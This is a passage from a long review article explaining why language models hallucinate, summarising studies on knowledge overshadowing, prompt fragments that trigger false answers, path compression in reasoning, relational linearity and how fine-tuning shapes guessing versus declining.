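| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | v1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% |

Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy of any model on the new version, but it gives more than four times as many wrong answers as Gemini 4 Carbon. When Fable doesn't get a question right, it gives a false answer about 69% of the time, compared with 11% for Carbon. So even among the best models of late 2026, predicting how many falsehoods a model will produce requires knowing how often it guesses, as well as which facts it lacks.

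A low hallucination rate doesn't imply much knowledge either. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate on the new version, 4%, but it isn't among the three best models by overall score. These figures imply that it answered at most about half the questions correctly. On the original version, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that must have declined almost every question it didn't answer correctly.

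The test is useful for comparing models under the same conditions, but these percentages don't measure how often a chatbot errs in everyday use. Artificial Analysis selected questions that frontier models found hard, and many chatbots can search the web.

The evidence on subject areas is weaker. Jackson and colleagues found that in late 2025 no model was the most reliable in every domain. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences, GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. But they scaled the scores separately for each domain, so their comparison doesn't show whether models hallucinate more about law than about medicine. *HalluHard* found no clear difference between domains in its short-question experiment. For now, how obscure a fact is seems to predict errors better than the field it belongs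 to.

### Requests for things that don't exist

A false assumption in a question can also lead a model into error. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) tested this with 270 programming requests that no correct code could satisfy. Some asked for something theoretically impossible, such as using a fixed amount of memory to count exactly how many different items appear in a stream of data, however many there are. Others named a plausible package or feature that didn't exist, such as a JavaScript package called `express-fastrouter`. A smaller group included misspelled names and familiar problems with an unusual twist. The researchers also wrote 91 similar requests that were possible, to check whether the models refused everything.

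The 17 open models tested produced ungrounded code for 54% of the 270 requests, refused 31%, and gave an acceptable answer without refusing, such as correcting a misspelled name, for the other 15%. They refused only once in 1,547 attempts at the possible tasks. A response that warned the user but wrote the code anyway counted as a hallucination, though two-thirds of the hallucinations included no warning.

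| Size of model | Theoretical impossibilities | Plausible nonexistent things | Nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion parameters | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14 to 32 billion | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion or more | 32% | 61% | 85% |

Larger models were much better at recognising theoretical impossibilities but still accepted most invented packages, probably because theoretical limits are systematic facts while package names are arbitrary. A model that has learned a theorem about memory can apply it to many requests it has never seen, but it can't use a rule to work out whether somebody has published a package called `express-fastrouter`. It would have to know the registry's contents or look the name up.

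The comparison between sizes is imperfect because Dasu and colleagues ran the smaller models with their weights rounded to save memory and the five largest at full precision, which may have widened the gap. Two models from one family, gpt-oss 20B and 120B, had the same overall hallucination rate of 46%. MiniMax-M3 was an exception among the large models, hallucinating on only 31% of the plausible nonexistent things. However, it sometimes used its whole output allowance on reasoning and never answered, even on some possible tasks.

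Here the user supplied the false name, whereas in Spracklen's and Churilov's tests the models invented it. A model that wouldn't invent `express-fastrouter` on its own may still write instructions for it when asked. Whether the request looked normal mattered most. Across all 17 models, 94% of responses to requests for nonexistent JavaScript packages were hallucinations, compared with only 14% when the request misspelled the name of a real package.

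The wording around the request also seemed to matter. Models hallucinated on 64% of requests that presented the task as an example for internal documentation, but on 43% of those that began by saying the user was learning the language. Each request appeared with only one wording, so differences between the tasks may explain part of the gap. Dasu and colleagues found the same order after adjusting for the average difficulty of each type of request.

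*PhantomBench* (2026) found a similar effect outside programming. Six models hallucinated 33.4% of the time when asked what a nonexistent concept meant, but 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed. Asking for a definition implies that the concept exists, just as asking for code implies that the package exists. This may help explain why *HalluHard* found models fairly good at declining fabricated items while Dasu and colleagues found them so ready to write code for fabricated packages, although the two tests also used different subjects and models.

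In Dasu's test of 17 open models, the request was a better predictor of hallucination than the model, explaining 34% of the variation in outcomes compared with 15%. Thirty-three of the 270 requests drew hallucinations from at least 16 of the models. The exact shares depend on the mix of requests, which ranged from obvious typos to convincing inventions, and the test included no closed frontier model.

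## How does a stronger association displace the right answer?

Models also make errors about famous subjects, such as saying that Obama was born in Chicago, and rarity doesn't explain these. Here the model seems to have learned another association more strongly than the one needed to answer the prompt. Several research groups have tried to work out when this happens.

### Knowledge overshadowing

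A model asked for a famous singer in North Korea may name Kim Jong Un, who is a politician. Only the word "singer" rules him out, and the rest of the prompt also fits much more common sentences about the country's leader. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives this example of what it calls *knowledge overshadowing*, in which a frequent association suppresses a rarer one that the prompt requires.

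A stronger association can displace the right answer even if the training text contains no mistakes. In one training set, six questions, each about a different invented event, begin with the same words. The answer to five of them is "Dubai", and the answer to the sixth is "Istanbul". A model that places the sixth event in Dubai has combined parts of two correct statements into a false one.

Zhang and colleagues measure the effect with a relative hallucination rate, R. They take the rate at which the model gives the common answer to the rare question, and divide it by the rate at which it gives that answer to the common question, where it is right. If a model answers "Dubai" for 90% of the Dubai events and 45% of the Istanbul events, R is 50%. They found that R follows three equations:

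R(P) = α log(P/P_c)

R(L) = β log(L/L_c)

R(S) = γ log(S/S_c)

- P is relative popularity, the number of training statements of the common kind divided by the number of the rare kind. In the Dubai example it is 5.
- L is relative length, the length of the whole prompt in tokens divided by the length of the part that distinguishes it from the common one. Zhang and colleagues count six shared tokens in the North Korea prompt and one distinguishing token ("singer"), so L is 7.
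- S is the size of the model, in parameters.

The constants α, β and γ set how steeply R rises. The thresholds P_c, L_c and S_c are the values at which each line reaches zero.

Doubling P adds the same amount to R whatever the starting value of P, because α log(2P/P_c) − α log(P/P_c) = α log 2. Going from 50 rival statements to 100 therefore raises R as much as going from 5 to 10. Suppose P_c is 1 and each doubling adds 10 percentage points. R is then 10% when the common kind of statement is twice as frequent as the rare kind, 20% at four times and 30% at eight times. R reaches 100% at 1,024 times, so the law can't hold beyond that ratio.

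Each equation describes a change in one quantity while the other two stay fixed. The law therefore doesn't cover cases where a rival fact becomes more popular and the prompt becomes longer at the same time.

### How well does the law hold?

To control P and L exactly, Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch on sentences made of randomly chosen tokens. They varied P from 2 to 100 and L from 1 to 100, and used ten models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters. R rose roughly linearly with the logarithms of P, L and the number of parameters.

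They then used these lines to predict the error rates of models they had fine-tuned, or trained further, on questions in ordinary English about topics such as the times and places of invented events. On average, the predictions were off by 8.0% of the actual rate, which is like forecasting 54% when the true rate is 50%. This is a good result, but the researchers knew P because they had built the training data. It is hard to count every way ordinary text states a fact, and Zhang and colleagues leave this problem open.

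An earlier paper from the same group provides a rough check on the straight line. In *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on similar questions with P at 10, 25, 50 and 100. For questions about places, each doubling of P raised the error rate by 6 to 8 percentage points, roughly the constant increase the law predicts. For questions about times, the increase per doubling grew from about 4 points to 8 and then 12, faster than the law predicts.

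The 2024 paper also looked for overshadowing in Olmo-7B, an open model whose training text, Dolma, is public. When asked for outstanding female AI scientists, the model included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men. When asked who was *not* a theoretical physicist known for the theory of relativity, it named Albert Einstein. In the first case, the researchers counted 431 mentions of the common kind in Dolma and none of the rare kind. In the second, the common kind was only 1.6 times as frequent. These examples show that overshadowing can occur in a model with ordinary training, but because they were selected, they don't test whether its rate follows the logarithm of P.

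There is even less evidence for larger commercial models. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o about a variation on Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment in which a living cat in a sealed box has a 50% chance of survival. In their version, the cat was already dead when it was put in the box. GPT-4o correctly gave a 0% chance that the cat was alive when the prompt described the setting briefly, but it answered 50% when the prompt described the box and its contents at greater length. The word "dead" made up a smaller part of the longer prompt, so the change is in the direction that the length equation predicts, but this is a single example.

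### Do larger models make more of these errors?

The size equation is the most surprising part of the law, since larger models usually know more. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at compressing what they learn into general patterns, but lose rare exceptions in the process. However, their own 2024 figures show only a weak effect within one model family. The table gives hallucination rates for Pythia models trained on random tokens.

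| Pythia model | P = 10 | P = 25 | P = 50 | P = 100 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million parameters | 46.6% | 74.2% | 92.6% | 95.8% | 77.3% |
| 410 million | 57.4% | 76.3% | 88.8% | 92.4% | 78.7% |
| 1 billion | 38.9% | 80.3% | 94.7% | 99.5% | 78.4% |
| 1.4 billion | 66.3% | 71.1% | 87.8% | 88.2% | 78.4% |
| 2.8 billion | 63.4% | 85.1% | 87.0% | 92.7% | 82.1% |

The average hardly changes between 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, and at P = 100 the smallest model makes more errors than the largest. Phi-2, a 2.8-billion-parameter model from another family, averaged 88.7%, which is 6.6 points above the Pythia model of the same size. That gap is wider than the one between the largest and smallest Pythia models, so when researchers compare models from different families, part of an apparent size effect may come from other differences between the families.

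The training sets were also tiny for a model with 13 billion parameters. The 2025 paper gives the size of its artificial data as 1.96 million tokens in one place and 19.6 million in another. Frontier models learn from vastly more text, in which even a fairly rare fact may appear thousands of times. The law uses only the ratio P, so it gives the same result for 100 statements against 1 as for 100,000 against 1,000. In the training examples printed by Zhang and colleagues, the rare fact appears in only one statement. But a large model might well learn a fact it has seen 1,000 times, however common the competing fact is.

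These results don't justify applying the size equation to the frontier models of 2026. The trend can reverse for other kinds of error, as it did in Dasu's tests with impossible programming tasks.

### Subtracting the stronger association

If overshadowing only hides the right answer, it should be possible to bring that answer back without retraining the model. Zhang and colleagues tried this with a method called CoDA. It hides part of the prompt, such as the word "African" in a request for a famous African researcher in machine learning, and computes the probabilities again. It then scores each plausible next token by

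log p(token, full prompt) − log p(token, prompt with the word hidden)

Suppose "Bengio" has a probability of 30% with the word "African" in the prompt and 40% without it, while an African researcher's name has a probability of 10% with the word and 1% without it. The ratios are 0.75 and 10, so CoDA picks the African researcher, although "Bengio" is more probable in both cases. The same comparison can help predict an error before the model writes it.

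CoDA raised Llama-2-7B-chat's accuracy on questions about the times of events from 41% to 65%. Zhang and colleagues also used NQ-Swap, a test that gives the model a document in which a different name has replaced the original answer. The model should answer with the new name, but it did so only 8.5% of the time without CoDA and 26.8% with it. So in some cases the model could still produce the right answer, but a stronger association had displaced it. Most of the NQ-Swap errors remained with CoDA, and those may have other causes.

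### Fragments that trigger an answer

Overshadowing explains why the model ignores part of a prompt, but not which of the remaining words produce the false answer. In *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025) look for those words. They use *subsequence* to mean any selection of tokens from the prompt, in their original order but possibly with gaps. In one of their examples, a model is asked for a successful singer born in New York whose first name begins with "El". Elvis Crespo would be correct, but the model tends to write "Elton John", who wasn't born there. Adding that the singer never watched *The Lion King* makes "Elton John" more likely, because John wrote songs for that film and the words "Lion King" strengthen the link to him despite the negation.

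Sun and colleagues measure the strength of such a link with

Ψ(output, fragment) = log [P(output, if the prompt contains the fragment) / P(output)]

If "Elton John" appeared in 1% of all answers but in 20% of answers to prompts containing "Lion King", Ψ would be log 20, or about 3.0 with natural logarithms. A value of zero would mean the fragment makes no difference.

In Sun and colleagues' simplified theory, the log-probability of an answer is its usual log-probability plus the Ψ values of the fragments in the prompt. If a false answer and the true one are about equally common in general, the model gives whichever has the larger sum. When the false answer's sum is much larger, the model makes a confident error, a category in which they include overshadowing. When the sums are close, or when no fragment points strongly to either answer, the choice depends on random sampling.

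The addition works only if fragments act independently, and they can't always do so. For example, if two fragments each multiplied a 1% chance by 20, the resulting probability would be 400%. The formula is best understood as a way of thinking about competing influences.

Nobody can list every prompt that contains a given fragment, so Sun and colleagues estimate Ψ by experiment. Their tracing algorithm works as follows:

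1. Take a prompt that led to a known false answer.
2. Make 512 variants by replacing randomly chosen tokens with others that the model represents similarly, such as "Robert" for "Raymond" or "died" for "born".
3. Run the model on the variants and calculate Ψ for each single token of the original prompt.
4. Keep the 20 best candidates, extend each by one more token from the prompt, calculate Ψ again and keep the best 20.
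5. Repeat until the fragment reaches the chosen length or stops improving.

To test the fragments, Sun and colleagues kept half of each prompt's tokens, filled the gaps with random tokens, words from other language models or whole new sentences, and counted how often the original falsehood came back. When their algorithm chose which tokens to keep, the falsehood came back 42.5% of the time in Olmo-7B and 46.5% in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. With the best existing method for finding influential tokens, the rates were 27.5% and 19.8%. Even when they kept only a quarter of the tokens and filled the rest at random, the falsehood came back more than 20% of the time in both models.

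These rates are harder to interpret when a question has only two possible answers, because a model that leans towards one of them will repeat its error whatever the prompt contains. The advantage over the other methods is better evidence than the rates themselves, because that tendency would raise the other methods' scores too.

Sun and colleagues gave GPT-4o a link to a 2014 paper on a preprint server and asked for a summary. It described a different, very famous paper from that year about a training method called Adam. The part of the prompt that triggered this error was mostly pieces of the link. When the researchers surrounded those pieces with random tokens, or with a sentence about a cat jumping over the moon, GPT-4o still named the Adam paper.

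Sun and colleagues also traced the links back to Dolma, the training text of Olmo-7B. For each trigger and false answer, they calculated what share of the documents containing the trigger also contained the answer. Across their test cases, this share had a correlation of 0.72 with how often the falsehood recurred in Olmo's output. The result fits their theory that frequent fragments produce larger corrections to the model's weights during training, so the model learns common associations before rare ones. However, common words appear in many documents and many answers regardless of the trigger, which could account for part of the correlation.

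### Remembered routes and shortcuts

Models give some false answers to questions that require connecting several facts. *When Do Hallucinations Arise?* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) treats this reasoning as movement over a graph, in which each person or thing is a point and each fact is an arrow from one point to another. To answer a question, the model has to follow arrows from the starting point to the target.

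In *path reuse*, a model follows a connection it learned in training even though the prompt leaves it out, much as someone who knows a city's bus network by heart might recommend a route that isn't running today. Dai and colleagues trained small models from scratch on a graph of ten points connected by arrows. Each prompt listed some of the arrows and asked for a route that used only those. Early in training, the models produced routes made of arrows that existed in the graph but were often missing from the prompt. Models trained on 20% of the roughly four million possible examples eventually learned to use only the listed arrows, but those trained on 0.1%, or about 4,000 examples, kept making these errors even as their predictions of the training text improved.

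*Path compression* appears later in training. If David leads to John and John leads to Kim, the model starts to jump straight from David to Kim, as if an arrow connected them. Dai and colleagues studied this on graphs of 1,000 points grouped into communities, with many arrows inside each community and few between them. The prompt now gave only the start and the target, so the model had to recall the route. On one graph with 100 communities, the share of valid routes rose from 96% after one pass through the training data to 97% after seven, then fell to 83% after 49. On a graph with 10 densely connected communities, it stayed above 99%.

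Dai and colleagues explain the shortcuts by assuming that the model confuses "comes next" with "comes soon after". Let λ₁ be the weight that the model gives to points one step away and λ₂ the weight it gives to points two steps away. In the simplest case, the model prefers the shortcut to the correct next step when

λ₂/λ₁ > 1 / (sum of 1/d over all the points that connect the start to the end of the shortcut)

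where d is the number of arrows leaving a connecting point. If John is the only connection between David and Kim and has four outgoing arrows, λ₂ must be more than four times λ₁. If John's only arrow leads to Kim, λ₂ just has to exceed λ₁. So the points at greatest risk are those with few onward links, and in the experiments the models did tend to skip such points and land on well-connected ones. The formula doesn't explain why λ₂ should grow during training, though. The evidence for that is the fall in accuracy.

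The effect also appeared in ordinary language, in a milder form. Dai and colleagues had Gemini turn routes through a graph of 500 imaginary people into 80-word stories, then trained new models on the stories. Early in training, the models' own stories included most of the people on a route, but later they left more of them out. A small model trained on real documents showed a similar pattern. These tests are weaker evidence about hallucination than the ones on bare graphs, because inventing an arrow is a falsehood and leaving someone out of a story may not be.

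Further training can remove some shortcuts. Dai and colleagues took models whose accuracy had fallen from 85% to 68% between the first and sixth passes. Rewarding these models for using real arrows raised accuracy by up to about 30 percentage points. Training on correct examples raised it by up to 20 points, but sometimes made the most affected models worse.

It is unclear how much path compression matters for large commercial models. They are probably trained on most documents far fewer than 49 times, although popular facts recur across many documents. Dai's models were also very small, with at most 24 layers.

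### When the prompt supplies the facts

Path reuse would be a practical problem if it also affected chatbots that receive tables or graphs from a database. Software usually converts these into short text statements such as "Conspiracy release_year 2001". In *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) studied errors that models make even though the prompt contains the answer. They mainly used Llama-2-7B-chat, giving it 5,000 questions about films, each with roughly 20 relevant facts.

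Li and colleagues calculated two scores for each response. One compares the model's attention to the facts that directly link the question to the answer with its attention to everything else. The other measures how closely the model's hidden states while writing the answer resembled its hidden states for the supplied facts. They then compared hallucination rates for responses above and below the median of each score. They later repeated the comparison with film questions that required two steps and with questions about tables.

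| Attention to the direct link | Resemblance to supplied facts | One-step film questions | Two-step film questions | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | 5.0% | 14.8% | 80.9% |
| High | High | 9.5% | 36.4% | 84.1% |
| High | Low | 10.9% | 54.4% | 85.9% |
| Low | Low | 22.2% | 18.4% | 87.5% |

Li and colleagues conclude that models hallucinate when they answer from memory instead of the supplied facts, and that resemblance is a more reliable sign of this than attention. The table only partly supports this conclusion. In every column, responses with high resemblance and low attention to the direct link have the lowest hallucination rate. But attention mattered more than resemblance on two-step questions, and neither mattered much on tables. For one-step questions, the correlations with hallucination were only about 0.05 for attention and 0.15 for resemblance.

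The scores also can't show that a false answer came from memory. A hidden state that doesn't resemble the supplied facts could come from a remembered answer, a misread row or a guess. NQ-Swap is a more direct test because it changes a fact in the document and checks whether the model's answer changes with it. We would still need to count how many of the wrong answers gave the original name to know how many came from memory. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is observational. Their attention score also depends on the location of the correct answer, so calculating it in this form requires already knowing the answer.

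### Comparing the explanations

Under all three main explanations, we would expect the same mistake about the North Korean singer. Kim Jong Un appears in more sentences about the country than any singer does, his name is strongly linked to the words "North Korea", and he would be a very well-connected point in a graph of facts. Michelle Obama was born in Chicago, so a shortcut from Barack Obama to his wife's birthplace could also produce the Chicago error. Cheang and colleagues would call this an associated hallucination, whichever explanation is right.

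The explanations differ on what would change the answer. Under Zhang's law, a longer description of the singer should help because it makes L smaller. In Sun's account, the effect depends on which words we add, since some may have their own links to a wrong answer. Sun's method can also identify which falsehood a fragment will trigger, whereas Zhang's law only predicts a hallucination rate from P, L and S.

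More training examples should reduce path reuse, while more passes through the same examples should increase path compression. If both predictions are right, a model could get better at following a prompt while its memory of the facts gets worse. Neither effect appears in Zhang's equations, which don't include the length of training.

| Explanation | What the researchers changed | What they only observed |
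|---|---|---|
| Overshadowing (Zhang and colleagues) | Frequency of rival facts, prompt length, model, scoring of next tokens | Counts of mentions in Olmo's training text |
| Subsequence associations (Sun and colleagues) | The rest of the prompt around a fragment | Link between Olmo's errors and its training text |
| Path reuse and compression (Dai and colleagues) | The graph, number of examples, length of training | Which points the models skipped |
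| Reverting to memory (Li and colleagues) | Mainly the type of question | Attention and hidden states |

The experiments on overshadowing and paths give good evidence that unbalanced or repetitive training data can cause these errors, at least in small models and artificial settings. Sun's experiments show that particular words in a prompt can cause them in models as large as Llama-70B, but the link to the training text is a correlation. Li's explanation has the weakest support. None of the four groups altered the hidden states, so their results are better evidence of when a stronger association displaces the right answer than of where in the model this happens.

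All of these explanations also need a rival association. When DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai, there was no obvious famous date for it to confuse with his. Sun's theory covers this case only as one where no fragment of the prompt points strongly to any answer, which doesn't explain where the dates came from.

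## Where does an invented answer come from when the model knows nothing?

DeepSeek-V3's three guesses at Adam Kalai's birthday were all wrong, but each was a valid date. Cheang and colleagues call errors like these unassociated hallucinations, and call errors such as placing Obama's birth in Chicago associated hallucinations. The model must have used something more general than a fact about Kalai. It may have learned the usual form of a birthday, or its later training may have made it tend to answer.

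### Learning what an answer looks like

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models on biographies of invented people, usually 64,000 of them. Each person had a unique name and six attributes, including a birth date, a birthplace and a university subject. The main model had 44 million parameters.

Every sentence gave the name and the kind of attribute before the value, as in "James Frida Zhu holds a degree in Statistics". Zucchet and colleagues could therefore measure the model's knowledge by its loss, which is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gives to the right value. There were 100 possible subjects. A model that knew the list but nothing about Zhu would give each subject a probability of 1%, for a loss of −ln 0.01, or about 4.6. They call this loss the no-knowledge baseline. A loss below the baseline shows some knowledge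 of individual people, and a loss above it means the model would do better by guessing evenly.

The model learned in three stages:

1. It quickly learned which values each attribute can take.
2. Its loss then stayed at the baseline for a while. The more people there were in the data, the longer this plateau lasted, almost in proportion.
3. It began to learn which value belonged to which person.

In the first stage, the model paid little attention to people's names when it predicted an attribute. It relied on the words that showed which attribute came next, so it could produce a well-formed answer about anyone before it could recall that person's actual attributes. Its attention shifted towards the names during the plateau. To test whether this shift mattered, the researchers restarted training with the attention patterns of a model that had already passed the plateau, and the new model had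 no plateau.

Zucchet and colleagues also tested the model on 16,000 people who were not in its training data. Ideally, it would have given each possible subject a 1% probability for these people. But soon after the plateau, as the model started to learn about individuals, its loss on the new people rose above the baseline because it had become confident in its answers about them. For example, a model that gave 90% to one subject at random and divided the rest equally would have an average loss of about 6.8 instead of 4.6. The model was still less confident about the new people than about those in its training data, which suggests that low confidence could give some warning. The researchers describe this part of their work as preliminary.

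The researchers leave open which people in the training data influence the answer for a stranger. People with similar names may do so. The researchers used a list of 1,000 surnames, so with 64,000 people, about 64 share each surname. A stranger called Zhu shares a surname with dozens of people whose details the model has stored, and the model may retrieve some of those details when given the new name.

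*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) indirectly supports this. Kaplan and colleagues taught new facts to models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Learning that an invented place called Bergadena was in Greece led the models to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the new places had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb42" instead of city-like names, even a million new facts did almost no damage to what the models already knew. They distinguish these errors, which replace facts the model used to know, from errors caused by gaps in its knowledge. But their results show that facts about similar names interfere with each other, as we would expect if the details a model invents about an unknown person came from people with similar names.

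### Why a country is easier to invent than a chief executive

Models invent answers more readily for some kinds of question than for others. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "What country is Tedoso Hall in?" The hall does not exist, but a model answered "United States". Asked for the chief executive of Dalete Systems, an invented company, a model named an invented person, "Golan Vekstein".

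Lu and colleagues suggest that some relations follow a simple rule inside the model. A rule that maps almost any landmark's representation to a country's will also produce a country for Tedoso Hall. There may be no such rule for chief executives, because a company's representation indicates little about who runs it unless the model has stored that fact. Without that fact, the model should be more likely to decline to answer.

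They measure how well such a rule works with *relational linearity*. The rule they test is an affine map, which multiplies a list of numbers **s** by a fixed matrix *W* and adds a fixed list **b**. For each relation and each model, they do the following:

1. Take real pairs, such as landmarks and their countries, from a dataset that Hernandez and colleagues published in 2024.
2. Run the model on each question followed by its answer. Average the hidden states over the subject's tokens at a middle layer to get **s**, and over the answer's tokens at a late layer to get **o**.
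3. Using three-quarters of the pairs, find the *W* and **b** that bring *W***s** + **b** closest to **o**, with a penalty for large numbers in *W*. Each relation has fewer pairs than a hidden state has numbers, so without the penalty many different maps would fit equally well.
4. Use the map to predict the answers for the remaining quarter, and score the predictions.

The score is

Δcos = average of [cos(*W***s** + **b**, **o**) − cos(**s**, **o**)]

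The cosine of two lists of numbers is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. If the map raises the cosine between a landmark and its country from 0.05 to 0.95, that pair scores the difference, 0.90. In Lu and colleagues' examples, the country relation has a linearity of 0.94 and the chief executive relation 0.62.

To test whether linearity predicts hallucination, researchers built SyntHal, a set of 3,000 questions about invented subjects, with 200 subjects for each of 15 relations. A search of Wikipedia and its sister database Wikidata found possible real matches for only 5 of the questions. The researchers put the questions to Gemma-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, and counted any specific answer as a hallucination.

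All four models hallucinated more on the more linear relations. The correlation across the 15 relations ranged from 0.58 for Llama to 0.84 for Mistral, so linearity accounts for 34% to 70% of the variation in hallucination between relations. The correlation was 0.90 for a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters and 0.58 for one with 123 billion.

Lu and colleagues then looked at questions about real subjects. The four models gave 13,960 answers that didn't match the dataset, and 81% of these were plausible, meaning they were at least the right type of thing. For example, one model named Nike as the developer of the iISO flash shoe, a camera part. The more linear the relation, the more of the wrong answers were plausible, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.82.

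The definition of "plausible" probably contributes to this result. An answer had to be something that exists, so when a model named "Salomon Menuhin" as the father of the violinist Yehudi Menuhin, the answer didn't count. Almost any country a model names will exist, but a first name and surname combined at random often won't belong to any known person. Questions about countries would therefore score well even if linearity had no effect.

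### A simple rule or a short list?

Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. They did not test whether altering the supposed rule inside a model makes the model invent fewer answers. They fitted the maps to real subjects and did not check whether the same maps produce models' answers about invented subjects.

How often each answer occurs may also explain part of the correlation. A relation with only a few common answers may be easier to fit with a map, and its answers may be easier to guess. To check this, Lu and colleagues calculated each relation's effective number of answers, which accounts for how common each answer is. Four equally common answers have an effective number of 4. If one makes up 97% of cases and the others 1% each, the effective number is only about 1.2.

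Once they controlled for the logarithm of this number, linearity was no longer a statistically significant predictor of hallucination (*p* = 0.09). It remained significant with five other controls, including the share of the most common answer. A regression using only the effective number of answers and the model's identity explained 61% of the variation in hallucination rates. Adding linearity raised this to 65%.

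The results fit the simpler idea that models guess more readily when there is a short list of likely answers. A linear map could be how the model chooses from that list or a by-product of the list being short, and with just 15 relations, it is hard to tell which.

Models don't always fall back on the best-known answer. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested them on questions with two scientists as the possible answers. The wrong scientist was the more famous one in 61% of all the questions, but in only 45% to 57% of those that models got wrong, depending on the model and settings. If fame attracted errors, the second share should have been higher than the first. These models had two names to choose from, so the test doesn't show what they would invent without any candidates.

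### The effect of instructions

For their main results, Lu and colleagues told models to answer "with a single short phrase". They repeated the test without this instruction, and again with an instruction to reply "I don't know" unless the model knew the answer. The table shows the average hallucination rates.

| Model | Told to give a short phrase | No instruction | Told to answer only if it knows |
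|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 63.5% | 37.8% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.5% | 0.1% | 0.03% |
| Mistral-7B | 48.0% | 26.7% | 3.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.1% | 27.2% | 0% |

Without any instruction, hallucination was still more common on linear relations for every model except Llama, which hardly hallucinated. With the last instruction, the models hallucinated too rarely to show a pattern. So linearity may help predict which questions models will answer with an invention, but the prompt largely determines how often they do so. The models could evidently decline in nearly all these cases, and Lu and colleagues cite evidence that many refusals depend on internal mechanisms for detecting a lack of knowledge. The test contained only invented subjects, so we can't tell how many answerable questions the same instruction would make the models decline.

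*PhantomBench* found that models which often declined questions about nonexistent things also tended to decline more questions about existing ones. The benchmark builds false concepts from parts of real ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry", and excludes any that appear in Dolma, Olmo's training text. Hallucination rates also depend heavily on the test. Qwen2.5-7B hallucinated on 87.1% of questions in Lu and colleagues' main experiment but only 9.1% in *PhantomBench*, where Gemma 3-12B hallucinated on 73.3%.

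### Default answers from fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also shape how a model responds when it lacks the relevant knowledge. The classic experiments, in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024), used Llama 2 7B, which is now an old model.

Fine-tuning data contain some questions that the base model can't answer. Kang and colleagues argue that the model struggles to learn the separate answers to these unfamiliar questions, but that it can still improve its predictions by learning which answers are common among them. This gives it a "blind guess", which is the same whatever the question. They write it as

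P_unf = the distribution P that minimises the total loss over the unfamiliar examples

In ordinary fine-tuning, P_unf is the distribution of answers in those examples. Suppose half of them have the answer B and half have C. A model that can't tell which is which will have a loss of ln 2, or 0.69, if it gives B and C 50% each, and ln 4, or 1.39, if it spreads its probability evenly over A, B, C and D.

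Kang and colleagues tested this on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions. They fine-tuned one model on data in which the four answer letters were equally common. For a second model, they changed only the unfamiliar examples, so that the answer was B for half of them and C for the other half. Both models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's answers drifted towards an even split between all four letters, and the second model's an even split between B and C.

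They ran a similar experiment on TriviaQA, which has short factual questions without answer options. A model fine-tuned only on correct answers gave more false answers as the questions became less familiar. A second model, trained with "I don't know" in place of the answers to unfamiliar questions, gave that reply more often instead. A third model was trained on just as many "I don't know" labels, but they were assigned regardless of familiarity, and its tendency to decline didn't depend on familiarity either.

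Reinforcement learning, which trains a model with rewards instead of example answers, gave a similar result. The model gained 2 points for a correct answer and lost 3 for a wrong one, so guessing at random among four options would score −1.75 points on average (a quarter of 2 minus three-quarters of 3). On unfamiliar questions, the model increasingly guessed when it also lost 3 points for "I don't know", and increasingly declined to answer when it lost none.

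In longer answers, the default can be a style, such as a level of detail. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on summaries of films and books and asked it about a programme called *Sam and Friends*. It described a small, yellow, furry dog that lived with a boy named Jimmy, in about as much detail as it gave for *The Hobbit*. A version trained with cautious rewards gave much less detail, describing the programme as a series of short films featuring puppets, but the researchers still marked "short films" as false.

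If the same thing happens with birthdays, a model's guesses should follow the distribution of unfamiliar birthdays in its fine-tuning data. Researchers who control those data could test this with Ansari's method.

### Later tests of the fine-tuning explanation

In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to two newer models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo 3 7B. They took 3,468 prompts and responses written by volunteers and broke each response into separate claims. For every factual claim, another model wrote five questions, and the base model answered each question twice. A claim counted as known if at least two of the questions got a supporting answer and no more than two got a contradicting one. The researchers then had the responses rewritten without the unknown claims, or replaced with a refusal if too little was left.

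They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on different versions of the data and asked it for biographies of 500 people with Wikipedia pages. The table shows how many biographies it declined to write and how many claims in the rest had support in Wikipedia.

| Fine-tuning data | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original responses | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| The base model's own responses | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% |
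| Claims with low probability removed | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% |
| Claims the base model can't recall removed | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |

Going by these figures, the last method cut the number of unsupported claims from about 9,000 to about 2,000. But the model also declined to write half the biographies and produced only half as many supported claims. Becker and colleagues found that it mostly refused to write about people on whom the ordinary version hallucinated.

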